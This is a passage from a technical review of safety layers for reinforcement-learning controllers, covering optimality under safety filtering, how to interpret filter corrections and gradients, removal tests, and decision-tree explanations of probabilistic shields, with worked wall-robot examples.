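Aliasing removes the pressure to propose safe actions, but it need not reduce performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove this for an idealised layer. Consider the largest set of states from which the machine can remain safe forever, and call an action safe if it is certain to keep the machine in that set. A perfect safety layer φ has two properties:

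1. Whatever action a the network proposes in state s, the executed action φ(s, a) is safe.
2. If a is already safe, then φ(s, a) = a.

The theorem also requires that training starts inside the set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the rewards nor the law of motion changes over time. The same layer must stay in place after training. Under these conditions, the machine never leaves the set during training, and a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges here if it still explores enough. If the network's return is within ε of the best possible with the layer in place, the network and layer together are within ε of the best safe controller.

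The proof of the last claim rests on the equation for the best achievable return V(s) from state s:

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, E is the average over chance events, and γ, which is less than 1, discounts future rewards. As a ranges over all possible proposals, φ(s, a) produces only safe actions, by the first property, and every one of them, by the second. The maximum is therefore the same as if the network could choose only among safe actions. Both problems lead to the same equation, which has only one bounded solution, so the best return is the same.

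In this equation the reward depends on the executed action, φ(s, a), so proposing an unsafe action carries no penalty of its own. The theorem therefore implies that designers can train a network for its task without regard to safety and lose no performance in the long run. It does not cover what that network would do without the safety layer.

Real layers are rarely perfect in this sense. The wall robot can stop at once, so with steps of 0.1 s any speed up to 10h is safe for the next step, but its layer allows only 0.5h. The same proof works if "allowed" replaces "safe". It shows that the robot performs as well as the best controller that respects the layer's limit, though a less cautious layer might permit a better controller.

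Oh and colleagues also tested the approach on two driving tasks with a simulated car. Computing a perfect safety layer was not feasible for a system with 40 or more measurements, so they used learned approximations. One version simulated each proposed action in advance and checked that the car could still stop safely afterward. It prevented every violation during training in all five repetitions of both tasks. The final scores matched or exceeded those of two methods without a safety layer.

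### Networks that adapt to their safety layer

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Turning Safety into Competence* that networks trained behind a safety layer learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections, even though the reward did not penalize corrections. In their simulated game, two four-legged robots each try to reach the other's end of the field first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

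Networks trained with the safety layer won 76.5% of their games. Wu and colleagues then added the same layer to four kinds of network that had trained without it. The robots using these networks became safer by up to 22.4 percentage points, but their win rates changed by at most 7.4 points and remained far below 76.5%. In a version of the game with an attacker and a defender, adding the layer cut the win rate of the best of these networks from 68.1% to 46.0%.

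Wu and colleagues attribute this to the networks, which they say kept proposing unsafe actions, so the layer kept interrupting them. This is plausible, but they don't report how often the layer corrected the networks, and win rates are only indirect evidence. Their layer was itself learned and had no formal guarantee. Even the robots trained with it broke a safety rule in 10% of games.

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with another learned layer that has no formal guarantee. When they left the layer's effects out of the network's training on a simulated driving task, the average return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 and the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 98.4%. They suggest that the network tended to propose more unsafe actions, which made it harder for the layer to learn.

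These findings are compatible with action aliasing. Two proposals receive the same reward if the layer turns them into the same action, but a corrected proposal can still receive less than a different, safe one. Suppose the wall robot could also steer, and its goal lay behind the wall. The layer would slow the robot almost to a standstill if it proposed to drive straight ahead, but would let it turn and reach the goal. The task reward would then be enough to teach the network to turn, even without a safety term.

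The layer's design also affects whether the network learns the limit. Suppose that, instead of trimming a speed above the limit, the layer stopped the robot for one step. At 2 m, a proposal of 3 m/s would produce no movement, while a proposal of 1 m/s would produce 1 m/s. A network with any reason to move forward would have to learn the limit. This is consistent with Hamilton and colleagues' results. Of the layers they tested, the one that helped learning most switched to a backup controller at the edge of a predefined safe set, rather than making the smallest possible change.

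A network trained with a safety layer learns to avoid the corrections that reduce its reward, which may not be the ones that prevent the worst accidents. A network that rarely triggers the layer near obstacles may have learned that obstacles are dangerous, or only that they waste time.

### When an explanation credits the wrong part

In some controllers the network contributes nothing to safety. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) tested a robot arm on three tasks close to people: sorting blocks while a person reached for others on the same table, taking blocks from a moving hand, and bringing a fork to a mouth (a printed face in the measured trials). Most of the networks were diffusion policies, which gradually turn random noise into a short sequence of movements resembling human demonstrations. The safety layer slowed or stopped the arm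 along its intended path.

Without the safety layer, the arm was in an unsafe state 56% of the time on average, and every run contained at least one violation. With the layer, there were no violations. A state counted as unsafe if the arm was moving too fast to rule out a harmful contact, given how the person might move, even if it struck no one. Task success was almost the same, at 79% without the layer and 80% with it. The networks had trained without a layer, so they had not become dependent on one. They had never learned to slow down for people, and this could not be seen from the success rates.

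For a controller with a safety layer, an analysis of inputs should cover both the action the network proposes and the action that is executed. Suppose the wall robot's network proposes 3 m/s at every distance. A plot of executed speed against clearance will show the robot starting to slow at 6 m and easing towards the margin. The safety layer causes this slowing, but every point on the plot also fits the false explanation that the network detects the wall and slows down. Measuring how much each input influences the executed action will show that clearance matters, which is true of the controller as a whole. The same measurement on the proposed action will show that clearance has no influence.

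A network that fails without its safety layer may still have information about the hazard. Yang and colleagues' robot had to get around obstacles to reach its goal, so the network trained with only the layer may well have encoded where they were, even if its commands would have driven the robot too close to them. Removing the layer shows only what a network does with its information, so finding out what information it has requires probes, which a later section covers.

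A network may also behave safely without the layer for reasons other than learned caution. Zhang and colleagues trained a humanoid to walk and to recover from pushes, with no layer and no reward for staying out of protected areas, which represented the space around people. It stayed out of them in 80% of walking runs, but in only 22% of runs that began with a push. Nothing in the training encouraged the robot to avoid these areas, so it may have had few occasions to enter them while walking. A removal test therefore needs a baseline, such as the 51.4% that Yang and colleagues measured for a network with neither layer nor safety reward. Against that baseline, 92.7% is good evidence that the network learned to avoid obstacles.

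### Is removing the layer a fair test?

One objection is that removing the safety layer changes the situations the network faces. With the layer in place, the network visits only states that the layer lets it reach. Without it, the network may drift closer to an obstacle than it ever came in training, and its mistakes there may be weak evidence of how it behaves in normal operation. These unfamiliar states could explain some of the fall from 98.8% to 38.7%.

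Adding a layer can have the same effect. Römer and colleagues compared their braking layer with a barrier-function layer, which pushed the arm sideways, away from the person. On the sorting task, the arm succeeded in 80% of runs with the braking layer and in 43% with the barrier layer. The barrier layer often pushed the arm into positions absent from the demonstrations, and the network had difficulty recovering from them.

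The objection is only partly right. Suppose two runs start from the same state, one with the layer and one without, and nothing in them is random. They are identical until the network makes a proposal that the layer would correct. The first such proposal therefore always comes in a state that the network also reaches in normal operation, so unfamiliar surroundings can explain only what happens afterwards. The network that Yang and colleagues trained with both the layer and a safety reward lost only 6 points when run without the layer, presumably because its proposals seldom took it anywhere new.

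A one-step test avoids the problem. The researcher leaves the layer on, records every proposal the network makes and checks it against the safety rule. The network never enters an unfamiliar state, and the test can even run on a real machine. But it does not show what would have happened if the robot had carried out the proposals, and it can make the network look either safer or less safe than a full run would.

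A count of rejected proposals can rank a controller that breaks the safety rule far above one that keeps it. Suppose one wall robot always proposes a speed of 0.55h, which is 10% above the limit. In a one-step test, the layer rejects every proposal. In a full run without the layer, the clearance shrinks by 5.5% in each step of 0.1 s, and the robot never reaches the margin. A second robot proposes exactly 0.5h until the clearance falls below 0.2 m, and then 3 m/s. If it starts at 2 m, its first 45 proposals are acceptable. Without the layer, the 46th moves it 0.3 m forward and across the margin.

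Recording the size of each violation, as well as the number of violations, helps to tell these cases apart. The first robot exceeds its limit by a tenth every time, while the second exceeds it once, by a factor of about 30. The drone that Findeisen and colleagues tested was more like the first robot, because most of its rejected proposals exceeded the limit only slightly.

In simulation, a researcher can also combine the two tests. The run starts from a state recorded with the layer on, continues briefly without the layer, and then restarts from another recorded state. For the wall robot, two seconds would be a natural length for each period without the layer, since that is the horizon built into its speed limit. A shorter period keeps the network closer to the states it normally encounters, but it can miss a mistake that takes longer to cause a collision.

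## What does the safety layer itself explain?

Running a controller without its safety layer shows how much the controller depends on the layer, but not why the layer changed one particular action. Answering that doesn't require any examples of violations. If the layer solves a small optimisation problem, an investigator can repeat the calculation for any recorded step and read off which rule changed the action, in which direction and how strongly. (A shield only looks up a list, so it has no such calculation to repeat. The next section covers how decision trees can make its list readable.)

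### Reading one correction

When the wall robot is 2 m from the margin and its network proposes 3 m/s, the layer returns the allowed speed closest to 3. In mathematical terms, it minimises ½(v − 3)² subject to v ≤ 1, where the ½ only simplifies the derivative. The standard method adds the constraint to the cost, weighted by the multiplier λ:

L = ½(v − 3)² + λ(v − 1)

At the solution, dL/dv is zero, so v − 3 + λ = 0. The multiplier λ cannot be negative, and it can be positive only if the constraint binds. If λ were zero, v would be 3, which exceeds the limit. The constraint therefore binds, which gives v = 1 and λ = 2.

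The multiplier measures how fast the cost would fall if the limit were relaxed. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 m/s lowers the cost from 2 to 1.805. This drop of 0.195 is about equal to the multiplier, 2, times the 0.1 m/s change in the limit.

The direction of the correction is also informative. For a single constraint, the correction is λa, as the first section showed. When the constraint comes from a barrier function, as in *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a is the direction in which changing the action raises the barrier value fastest. This direction depends on the state but not on the network's proposed action, so in any given state the proposal affects only the size of the correction.

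Multipliers can distinguish cases that look identical from outside. Suppose two robots stand still at the margin, where the speed limit is zero. The first robot's network outputs 0 m/s and the second's outputs 3 m/s. Both robots execute 0 m/s and the constraint binds for both, but the multiplier is 0 for the first and 3 for the second. Without the constraint, the first robot would stay still and the second would drive forward at once. The drone that stalled at a bend was in the second situation. Control theorists call such resting points boundary equilibria, and *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) studies when a safety layer creates them.

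A multiplier's size depends on how the constraint is scaled. If a programmer writes the limit v ≤ 1 as 10v ≤ 10, the robot still drives at 1 m/s, but the multiplier drops from 2 to 0.2. The product λa, the push itself, stays the same, so it is better for comparing constraints.

### Several constraints at once

With several constraints, the correction is a sum of pushes, one for each constraint with a positive multiplier:

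u = u₀ + λ₁a₁ + λ₂a₂ + …

Suppose a robot can move forward at speed p and left at speed q. A wall ahead requires p ≤ 1, and a second wall, which runs diagonally across its path, requires p + q ≤ 2. The network proposes (2, 3), which violates both constraints. The safety layer returns (0.5, 1.5), where only the diagonal wall's constraint binds, because the correction for that wall already slows the robot enough for the wall ahead. A list of the constraints that the proposal violated would therefore include the one for the wall ahead, even though it did not affect the correction.

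The list can also be too short. Suppose a third rule requires q ≤ p because the robot might tip over if it moved sideways faster than forward. The proposal (3, 2) satisfies this rule, but if the layer only cut the forward speed to 1, the result would be (1, 2), which violates it. The table shows the multipliers for the proposal (3, 2) under different sets of rules.

| Rules in force | Executed action | Multiplier, wall ahead | Multiplier, diagonal wall | Multiplier, tipping |
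|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall ahead and diagonal wall | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | – |
| Wall ahead and tipping | (1, 1) | 3 | – | 1 |
| All three | (1, 1) | 1 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

In the second row, the tipping rule pushes the robot forward by 1 as well as reducing its sideways speed, so the wall ahead has to push back by 3 for a net reduction of 2. In the last row, the multipliers are no longer unique. The tipping rule's multiplier can be any t between 0 and 1, with 1 + 2t for the wall ahead and 1 − t for the diagonal wall. One program may therefore correctly report that the diagonal wall pushed the robot and the tipping rule did not, while another correctly reports the reverse.

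The same happens if two sensors detect the same wall and the designer enters a constraint for each. The two multipliers must add up to 2, but any split is valid. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) gives formulas for the multipliers with any number of constraints, whereas earlier closed formulas covered one or two. It excludes the ambiguous cases by assuming that the binding constraints are linearly independent, meaning no vector a is a combination of the others. This assumption always fails when three constraints bind on a two-component action.

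An investigator can still get a definite answer by deleting rules and solving again. Without the rule for the wall ahead, the robot would execute (1.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 1), so that rule was necessary. Deleting only the diagonal wall rule or only the tipping rule leaves the action at (1, 1), but deleting both changes it to (1, 2). Either of those two rules, together with the rule for the wall ahead, was therefore enough to produce (1, 1).

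Sometimes no action satisfies every constraint. If the wall requires v ≤ 1 and a vehicle behind requires v ≥ 1.5, there is no executed action to explain and there are no multipliers. The explanation is then that the two rules contradict each other, because together they imply 1.5 ≤ 1. For linear constraints, a standard calculation can always find such a contradiction and identify the rules involved. For machines with linear laws of motion, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) also describes the set of states in which the layer has a solution and identifies conflicts that remain however the designer sets the gains, which play the role of α in the wall example.

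Multipliers are also unreliable just before a conflict. If the vehicle behind requires at least 1 m/s and the wall allows at most 1 m/s, the wall and vehicle multipliers for a proposal of 3 m/s can be 2 and 0, or 102 and 100. A very large multiplier can mean that two rules are about to conflict, even though the correction is small.

Binding constraints can also explain a controller as a whole. For linear systems with linear constraints, *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* divides the state space into flat-sided regions. Within each region, the same constraints bind and one linear formula gives the executed action. With a neural network in front of the safety layer, the regions may have curved borders and the formulas are more complicated. But an investigator can still label every recorded step with its binding constraints and plot where each one binds.

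### What the layer does to gradients

Many interpretability methods score an input by its gradient, which is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. A safety layer alters these scores in a way that is easy to misread.

When one constraint binds, the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposed action is I − aaᵀ/‖a‖², as the previous section showed. The layer therefore cancels any small change in the proposal along a, but passes on in full any small change perpendicular to a, which is along the constraint's boundary. For example, when the robot in the plane faces only the wall ahead, small changes in the network's proposal can affect the robot's sideways speed but not its forward speed.

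The effect of an input x, such as a sensor reading, has two parts. If a does not depend on x, they are

∂u/∂x = (I − aaᵀ/‖a‖²) ∂u₀/∂x + (a/‖a‖²) ∂b/∂x.

The network contributes the part along the boundary, and the barrier contributes the part along a. If a also depends on x, the barrier adds more terms, but the network's gradient is still multiplied by the same matrix.

When the action has only one component, there is no direction along the boundary, so the network's part is zero. For the original wall robot, a = −1 and b = −0.5h, so the barrier's part is (−1)(−0.5) = 0.5. The table gives the gradients when the operator requests 3 m/s and the network proposes whatever the operator requests.

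| Clearance | Proposed speed: effect of request | Proposed speed: effect of clearance | Executed speed: effect of request | Executed speed: effect of clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 m | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The table shows why the previous section recommended separate attributions for the proposed and executed actions. Near the wall, attributing only the executed speed would suggest that the network ignores the operator, and attributing only the proposed speed would hide the effect of the clearance.

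A zero gradient also doesn't rule out an effect from larger changes. At 2 m, changing the request from 3 to 2.9 m/s has no effect, but a request of 0.5 m/s would have slowed the robot. The sufficient reason for the speed of 1 m/s therefore includes the request, even though its gradient is zero. A later section covers proofs of this kind for real networks.

Each additional independent constraint that binds removes another direction of the network's influence. Markgraf and colleagues note that the loss is greatest at the corners of the allowed set, where several constraints meet. At a corner in two dimensions, the network's gradient disappears. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares projection, which has this effect, with a ray mask, which keeps some of the network's influence in every direction. Anyone interpreting gradients therefore has to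 know which kind of layer the controller uses.

### Controllers designed to be readable

Some researchers have tried to design safety mechanisms that are easier to interpret. *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks* (Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues, 2020) presents ConstraintNet, a network that receives the region of allowed outputs as an additional input. The region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and the network computes a positive weight for each corner. The weights add up to 1, so the output, which is the weighted average of the corners, always lies inside the region.

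For the wall robot at 2 m, the region would run from 0 to 1 m/s. If the network gave the upper end a weight of 0.9, the robot would drive at 0.9 m/s. The methods above do not apply because there is no separate proposed speed to correct, but the weight shows what share of the permitted speed the network used. Weights are harder to interpret for regions with more corners, because different weights can produce the same action. The centre of a square, for instance, is the average of all four corners, but also of two opposite ones.

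Brosowsky and colleagues argue that the region is interpretable because a person can see which outputs it rules out. In their safety example, one car follows another, and the upper end of its region is the highest acceleration from which it could still brake in time without braking too hard or too abruptly. They also describe a network that locates eyes and noses in photographs and must place the eyes above the nose. Both examples are illustrations without measured results. The region shows what the controller could not do, but an ordinary network still determines the output within it. That network also receives the region as an input, so a different region may change the weights on the corners as well as the corners themselves.

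Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies*, apply the constraints one at a time. Their network outputs a probability distribution over actions. A fixed transformation maps this distribution into the region that the first constraint allows, another maps the result into the region for the next constraint, and so on. An investigator can plot the distribution after each step to see how each constraint changed it.

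They tested the method on a simulated point that had to reach a series of goals without hitting obstacles or letting its battery fall below 20%. As the battery ran low, the battery transformation pulled the actions towards the nearest charging station. The obstacle transformation came last, so it took priority. If the two constraints conflicted, the point would avoid the obstacle even if its battery ran down. In three training runs, the controller learned about as fast as one without constraints and satisfied the constraints almost perfectly throughout.

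However, the plots depend on the order of the transformations. Reversing two of them can change both the final distribution and how much of the change each constraint appears to cause. The transformations also move actions that were already safe, so a large shift doesn't mean that the original action was dangerous. Rietz and colleagues suggest that the plots could reveal an overly permissive transformation, and acknowledge that the initial distribution still comes from a black-box network.

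BarrierNet, which the first section introduced, lets the network set the barrier's caution. Xiao and colleagues call it an interpretable layer. They tested it in simulation on merging traffic and on robots that steered around an obstacle in two and three dimensions. In the traffic task, a car had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. The barrier is h = gap − 1.8v, where v is the car's own speed. The gap changes at the difference between the two speeds, so the barrier condition limits the acceleration u:

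1.8u ≤ (v_front − v) + p(gap − 1.8v)

Here p is the factor the network outputs. Suppose the car drives at 20 m/s, 50 m behind a car driving at 18 m/s. With p = 0.5 it may accelerate at up to 2.8 m/s², but with p = 0.1 it must brake slightly. In this situation p, which can be read directly, determines whether the car may accelerate or must brake. Xiao and colleagues found that p fell when the constraint began to bind, which they take as evidence that the layer adapts to its surroundings.

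Training only partly supports reading p as the network's caution and the reference action as its intention. In the traffic task, the executed acceleration is the lower of the reference and the limit. When the limit is lower, training does not determine how far above it the reference should be, because of the action aliasing described in the previous section. When the reference is lower, small changes in p have no effect, so training does not determine p. Each number is therefore informative mainly on the steps where it determined the action.

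The two-dimensional robot has a further ambiguity. It controls its acceleration, so the barrier construction applies twice and produces two factors, p₁ and p₂. The resulting condition contains only their sum and product, so swapping their values, such as 0.5 and 2, gives the same limit. An investigator therefore cannot assign a separate meaning to each factor.

These ambiguities do not weaken the protection. The robot avoided the obstacle even when Xiao and colleagues made the obstacle larger than in training, while a robot controlled by a network without the layer hit it. In the traffic task, the time gap could dip slightly below 1.8 seconds because the layer enforced the condition at each update but not between updates.

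Zhao and colleagues give the network even more control over the layer. In a simulated task with three obstacles, their learned caution term reduced the mean cost to 226, compared with 379 for a conventional layer with the better of two fixed settings, with no violations in either case. But a network also determines where on the constraint's boundary the action ends up, so the correction is no longer always the shortest one, and the multiplier does not explain the learned part of it.

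### A network that can be read as a matrix

Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *POLICEd RL*, build the guarantee into the network and use no safety layer. They define a buffer, a strip of states just in front of the forbidden region, and force the network to be exactly affine there. For every state s in the buffer, the action is

u = Ds + e,

where D is a fixed matrix and e a fixed vector. Training must then ensure that the machine never moves towards the forbidden region while it is in the buffer. Because the network is affine, it is enough to check the buffer's corners, with a margin for how far the machine's real motion departs from a linear approximation.

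For the wall robot, the buffer could be the last metre before the margin, with the speed towards the wall given by v = 0.2h − 0.3, where h is the distance to the margin in metres. The robot backs away at 0.3 m/s when h = 0 and at 0.1 m/s when h = 1. Because the formula is linear, the robot also backs away everywhere in between. The coefficient 0.2 means that the robot retreats 0.2 m/s faster for each metre it is closer to the margin. A gradient would give the same number for a single state, but the coefficient applies throughout the buffer.

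Bouvier and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum and a seven-joint robot arm. In 500 test runs, the arm never broke its constraint, and it reached its target in 93.4% of runs. An ordinary network trained with the same penalty for violations kept to the constraint in 28.4% of runs. The guarantee holds only if the margin is large enough, and they estimated the margin from samples of the machine's motion.

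The affine region is there to simplify the proof, not to explain the controller, and a matrix for a real machine is harder to read than the wall example suggests. The arm's network receives seven joint angles and the three coordinates of its tip, and outputs seven changes of angle, so D has 70 entries. The joint angles determine where the tip is, so an entry that gives the effect of moving the tip while all the angles stay the same describes something the arm cannot do. Outside the buffer, the network is as hard to interpret as any other, so the matrix does not explain why the arm approached the forbidden region.

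### Do people understand the corrections?

None of the experiments on these designs measured whether a person understood the controller better. The closest evidence comes from *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), in which 83 people drove in a racing simulator. A human driver, not a network, proposed the actions, and the safety layer was learned and had no formal guarantee. Whenever the safety layer intervened, arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of its correction to the steering, throttle and brakes.

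One group of drivers had a barrier-style layer that made the smallest change it could find, another had a layer that took over completely at the last moment, and a third drove without assistance. The barrier-style layer intervened more often, during 30.3% of the driving time compared with 19.7% for the last-moment layer, but its average correction was smaller. Drivers who had it felt more in control than those with the last-moment layer.

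To measure interpretability, Oh, Lidard and colleagues asked drivers how much they agreed with two statements, one that the assistant's actions made sense and the other that they sometimes couldn't figure out why it acted. The researchers reported no significant difference between the groups. Answers to the two statements were also only loosely consistent, with a reliability score of 0.56, below the usual minimum of 0.70. Both assisted groups saw the arrows, so the experiment could not show whether the arrows helped. A better test would be to ask drivers to predict when and in which direction the layer would intervene next.

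### What the layer cannot explain

A multiplier of 2 explains why the wall robot drove at 1 m/s instead of 3 m/s, but not why the network proposed 3 m/s. The safety layer makes the same correction whether the network followed the operator's request, failed to detect the wall or learned to rely on the layer, so explaining the proposal requires looking inside the network. On steps where the layer changes nothing, it shows only that the proposal was acceptable.

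Even the correction is hard to explain if the barrier is learned. The racing layer used a network that took in 133 measurements and estimated how close the car would come to leaving the track or hitting another car. A single constraint covered both failures, so when it limited the driver's action, an observer could not tell from the constraint which failure was close. A second network proposed a safe fallback action, and the layer moved the driver's action towards it. The arrows showed exactly what the layer did, but explaining why it did so would require interpreting both networks. Researchers can test whether a learned barrier is valid, as a later section explains, but validity does not necessarily make a barrier easier to interpret.

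## How can a shield's decisions be made readable?

A shield contains a table of the actions, such as "brake" or "keep speed", that it allows in each state, but no multipliers to read. The table doesn't include the reasons for allowing or blocking an action. The calculation used to build it does, and researchers have begun to turn that calculation into explanations.

### From a model to a table

Engineers compute a shield from a Markov decision process, a model that lists a finite number of states, the actions available in each state and the probability of each possible next state. The risk of a state is the probability that the machine breaks the rule within the next h steps even if it always takes the safest action. The risk of taking action a in state s is the average risk of the states it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

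risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1)

The sum runs over all next states s′. States that break the rule have a risk of 1, and the risk of every other state is the lowest risk among its actions. A program starts at h = 0, where only the rule-breaking states have any risk, and then extends the calculation one step at a time.

Suppose the wall robot can no longer stop instantly. It drives at 0, 1 or 2 m/s, and once a second it either brakes or keeps its speed. Braking reduces the speed by 1 m/s, but with probability 0.1 the wheels slip and the speed stays the same. The robot then drives for a second at the resulting speed and breaks the rule if it passes the margin. The table gives the risks at 2 m/s over an unlimited number of steps, and the actions a shield allows if the designer sets a threshold of 0.075.

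| Clearance | Risk of braking | Risk of keeping speed | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.19 | 1 | Brake (lowest risk) |
| 2 m | 0.109 | 1 | Brake (lowest risk) |
| 3 m | 0.020 | 0.19 | Brake |
| 4 m | 0.011 | 0.109 | Brake |
| 5 m | 0.002 | 0.020 | Brake, keep speed |

If the robot is 3 m away and keeps its speed of 2 m/s, it has still not crossed the margin a second later, but it is then only 1 m away. Even braking at that point has a risk of 0.19, so keeping speed at 3 m away has the same risk. At 1 and 2 m, no action meets the threshold, so the shield chooses the action with the lowest risk.

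*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced the first shields for reinforcement learning, which tolerated no violations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) allowed small risks, because in many environments no course of action is perfectly safe. It uses a relative threshold, which compares the risk of each action with that of the safest action in the same state. At 5 m, keeping speed is ten times as risky as braking, so a shield that allowed at most twice the lowest risk would block keeping speed, even though its risk is only 2%.

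A risk threshold doesn't limit the total risk of a series of actions, because the risk of each action is calculated as if the machine will take the safest actions afterwards. Jansen and colleagues point out that a series of bad choices can lead to a violation with high probability even if the shield allows each one. If a robot takes 20 actions that each carry an independent 5% risk, the chance of at least one violation is 64%. Only a threshold of zero, with risk calculated over an unlimited number of steps, rules out violations, and then only if the machine starts in a state where it can remain safe and behaves as the model predicts.

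Looking far ahead takes a lot of computation. Jansen and colleagues built a shield for the player in the arcade game Pac-Man. Leaving the score out of the model reduced it from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹², but the shield still looked only ten steps ahead. With one ghost, it raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With four ghosts, the share stayed at zero because ten steps were too few to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player.

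### Why the table explains little

The entry for 3 m and 2 m/s is "brake". It doesn't show whether keeping speed would cause a collision immediately or later, how likely the collision would be, or how much more clearance the robot would need. A reader can work out the pattern by comparing five rows, but shields for realistic tasks have thousands of entries or more.

The missing reasons can only come from the model. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proves this for models without chance events in which some safe strategy exists. In such models, exactly one table of allowed actions prevents every violation while interfering as little as possible. The model and the safety rule determine every entry in that table, regardless of how the network was trained.

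### Replacing the table with three trees

In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) use decision trees to explain a shield's decisions. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the state, with an answer at the end of each branch. Their method builds one tree in advance and two more when a user asks about a particular situation.

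The first tree sorts all states into four categories. In a safe state every action meets the risk threshold, and in a critical state only some do. In a dangerous state none do, though the machine has not yet broken the rule, and in an unsafe state it already has. At 2 m/s, the wall robot's state is safe at 5 m, critical at 3 or 4 m, and dangerous at 1 or 2 m.

Rieder and colleagues illustrate the method with a car at position 3 and an obstacle at position 7. The user wants to know why the car may not keep its speed. According to the first tree, the state is critical because the distance to the obstacle is between 3 and 10 m.

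The second tree covers only the states on the same branch of the first, and it gives the allowed actions. Here the car may only brake, because the obstacle is less than 5 m away. At a greater distance it could also keep its speed, so the tree shows what would have to change to get a different answer. For dangerous states, the second tree shows which action is least risky.

The third is an execution tree, which shows what could happen after the blocked action. If the car kept its speed, it would move to position 5, and from there even braking would end in a collision within two steps.

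The program builds an execution tree by assuming that the machine takes the blocked action once and the safest available action at every later step, so that only chance determines what happens. It lists the paths that end in a violation, starting with the most probable, and stops when their total probability exceeds the threshold. In the most probable path for the wall robot at 3 m, the robot keeps its speed and then slips when it brakes at 1 m. This path has a probability of 0.1, which is above the threshold of 0.075, so the program stops. It leaves out a second path, with probability 0.09, in which the first braking works and the next one fails. The tree therefore shows enough risk to justify the block, but not the full risk of 0.19.

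These violations come from the model, so the controller never has to commit them. They are synthetic counterexamples, and they supply the unsafe behaviour that the controller's own records lack. This is possible because the model predicts the result of every action, including those the shield always blocks. (A later section covers ways to construct counterexamples without such a model.)

### A blocked move on a frozen lake

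Rieder and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, a standard simulated task in which an agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Each move has a 0.05 probability of slipping in an unintended direction. The risk threshold was 0.075 with no limit on the number of steps, so the shield made falls less likely but did not rule them out.

At position (6, 7), the shield blocked a move north. The paths in the execution tree that ended in a hole had a total probability of 0.08, just above the threshold. If the tile to the north had been a hole, the path into it would alone have had a probability of 0.95, so the danger must have come from slipping. A slip on the first move can account for at most 0.05 of the total, so the rest must come from slips on later moves. A shield that looked only one move ahead would have allowed the agent to go north.

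The explanation also depends on the threshold the designer sets. With a threshold of 0.1, these paths would not have been enough to justify the block, and the program would have had to look for more.

### How much smaller are the trees?

Rieder and colleagues also computed shields for a simulated highway car that had to stay 20 m from other vehicles, and for an aircraft that had to follow the centre line of a taxiway. Both shields had a threshold of zero, which guarantees safety within the model. They trained networks only for the highway because they did not have access to the aircraft simulator.

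The table compares the number of entries in each shield with the number of nodes in the trees, counting both questions and answers. The last column gives the number of nodes in the first tree plus the average number in a second tree, since a user who asks about a critical state needs both.

| Task | Shield entries | One tree for the whole shield | First tree | Second tree (average) | First and second together |
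|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 2 lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Highway, 2 lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 | 42 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 | 19.5 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 | 102.1 |
| Taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 | 27 |
| Taxiing on slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 | 38 |

Using a single tree accounts for most of the reduction. In the hardest highway task, it cuts 232,216 entries to 555 nodes, and splitting the tree cuts the number a user needs to about 102. An appendix to the paper gives somewhat different sizes for this task, just under 70 nodes for the first tree and an average of 36 for the second. In three of the six tasks, splitting brings no gain because the two trees together are slightly larger than the single one. Averages can also mislead, since with two lanes and variable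 speed, one of the second trees had 81 nodes and the others were small.

On random Frozen Lake grids of up to 50 × 50 tiles, the trees stayed small when holes covered about 4% of the grid but grew when holes covered 20%. When several holes surround a tile, the state is often dangerous rather than critical, and a tree needs more tests to tell the two apart.

### Is a smaller tree easier to understand?

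Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by tree size and left a user study to future work. Size matters to someone checking the whole shield, but a user who asks about one decision follows only one branch. If the trees were perfectly balanced, reaching an answer would take about eight questions in the 555-node tree and nine or ten in total across the two smaller trees. Real trees are rarely balanced, and Rieder and colleagues do not report branch lengths.

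The number of nodes also doesn't measure how complex each question is. Many of the trees are compact because the researchers supplied quantities by hand, such as the distance to the nearest hole. In one highway question, a single node uses the distance that would remain if the car accelerated, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead minus both the amount the gap would shrink in the next step and the 20 m safety distance. Rieder and colleagues say that another hand-designed quantity would drastically shrink the tree for the hardest highway task, but that designing it requires more detailed knowledge of the task. They hope to automate this step.

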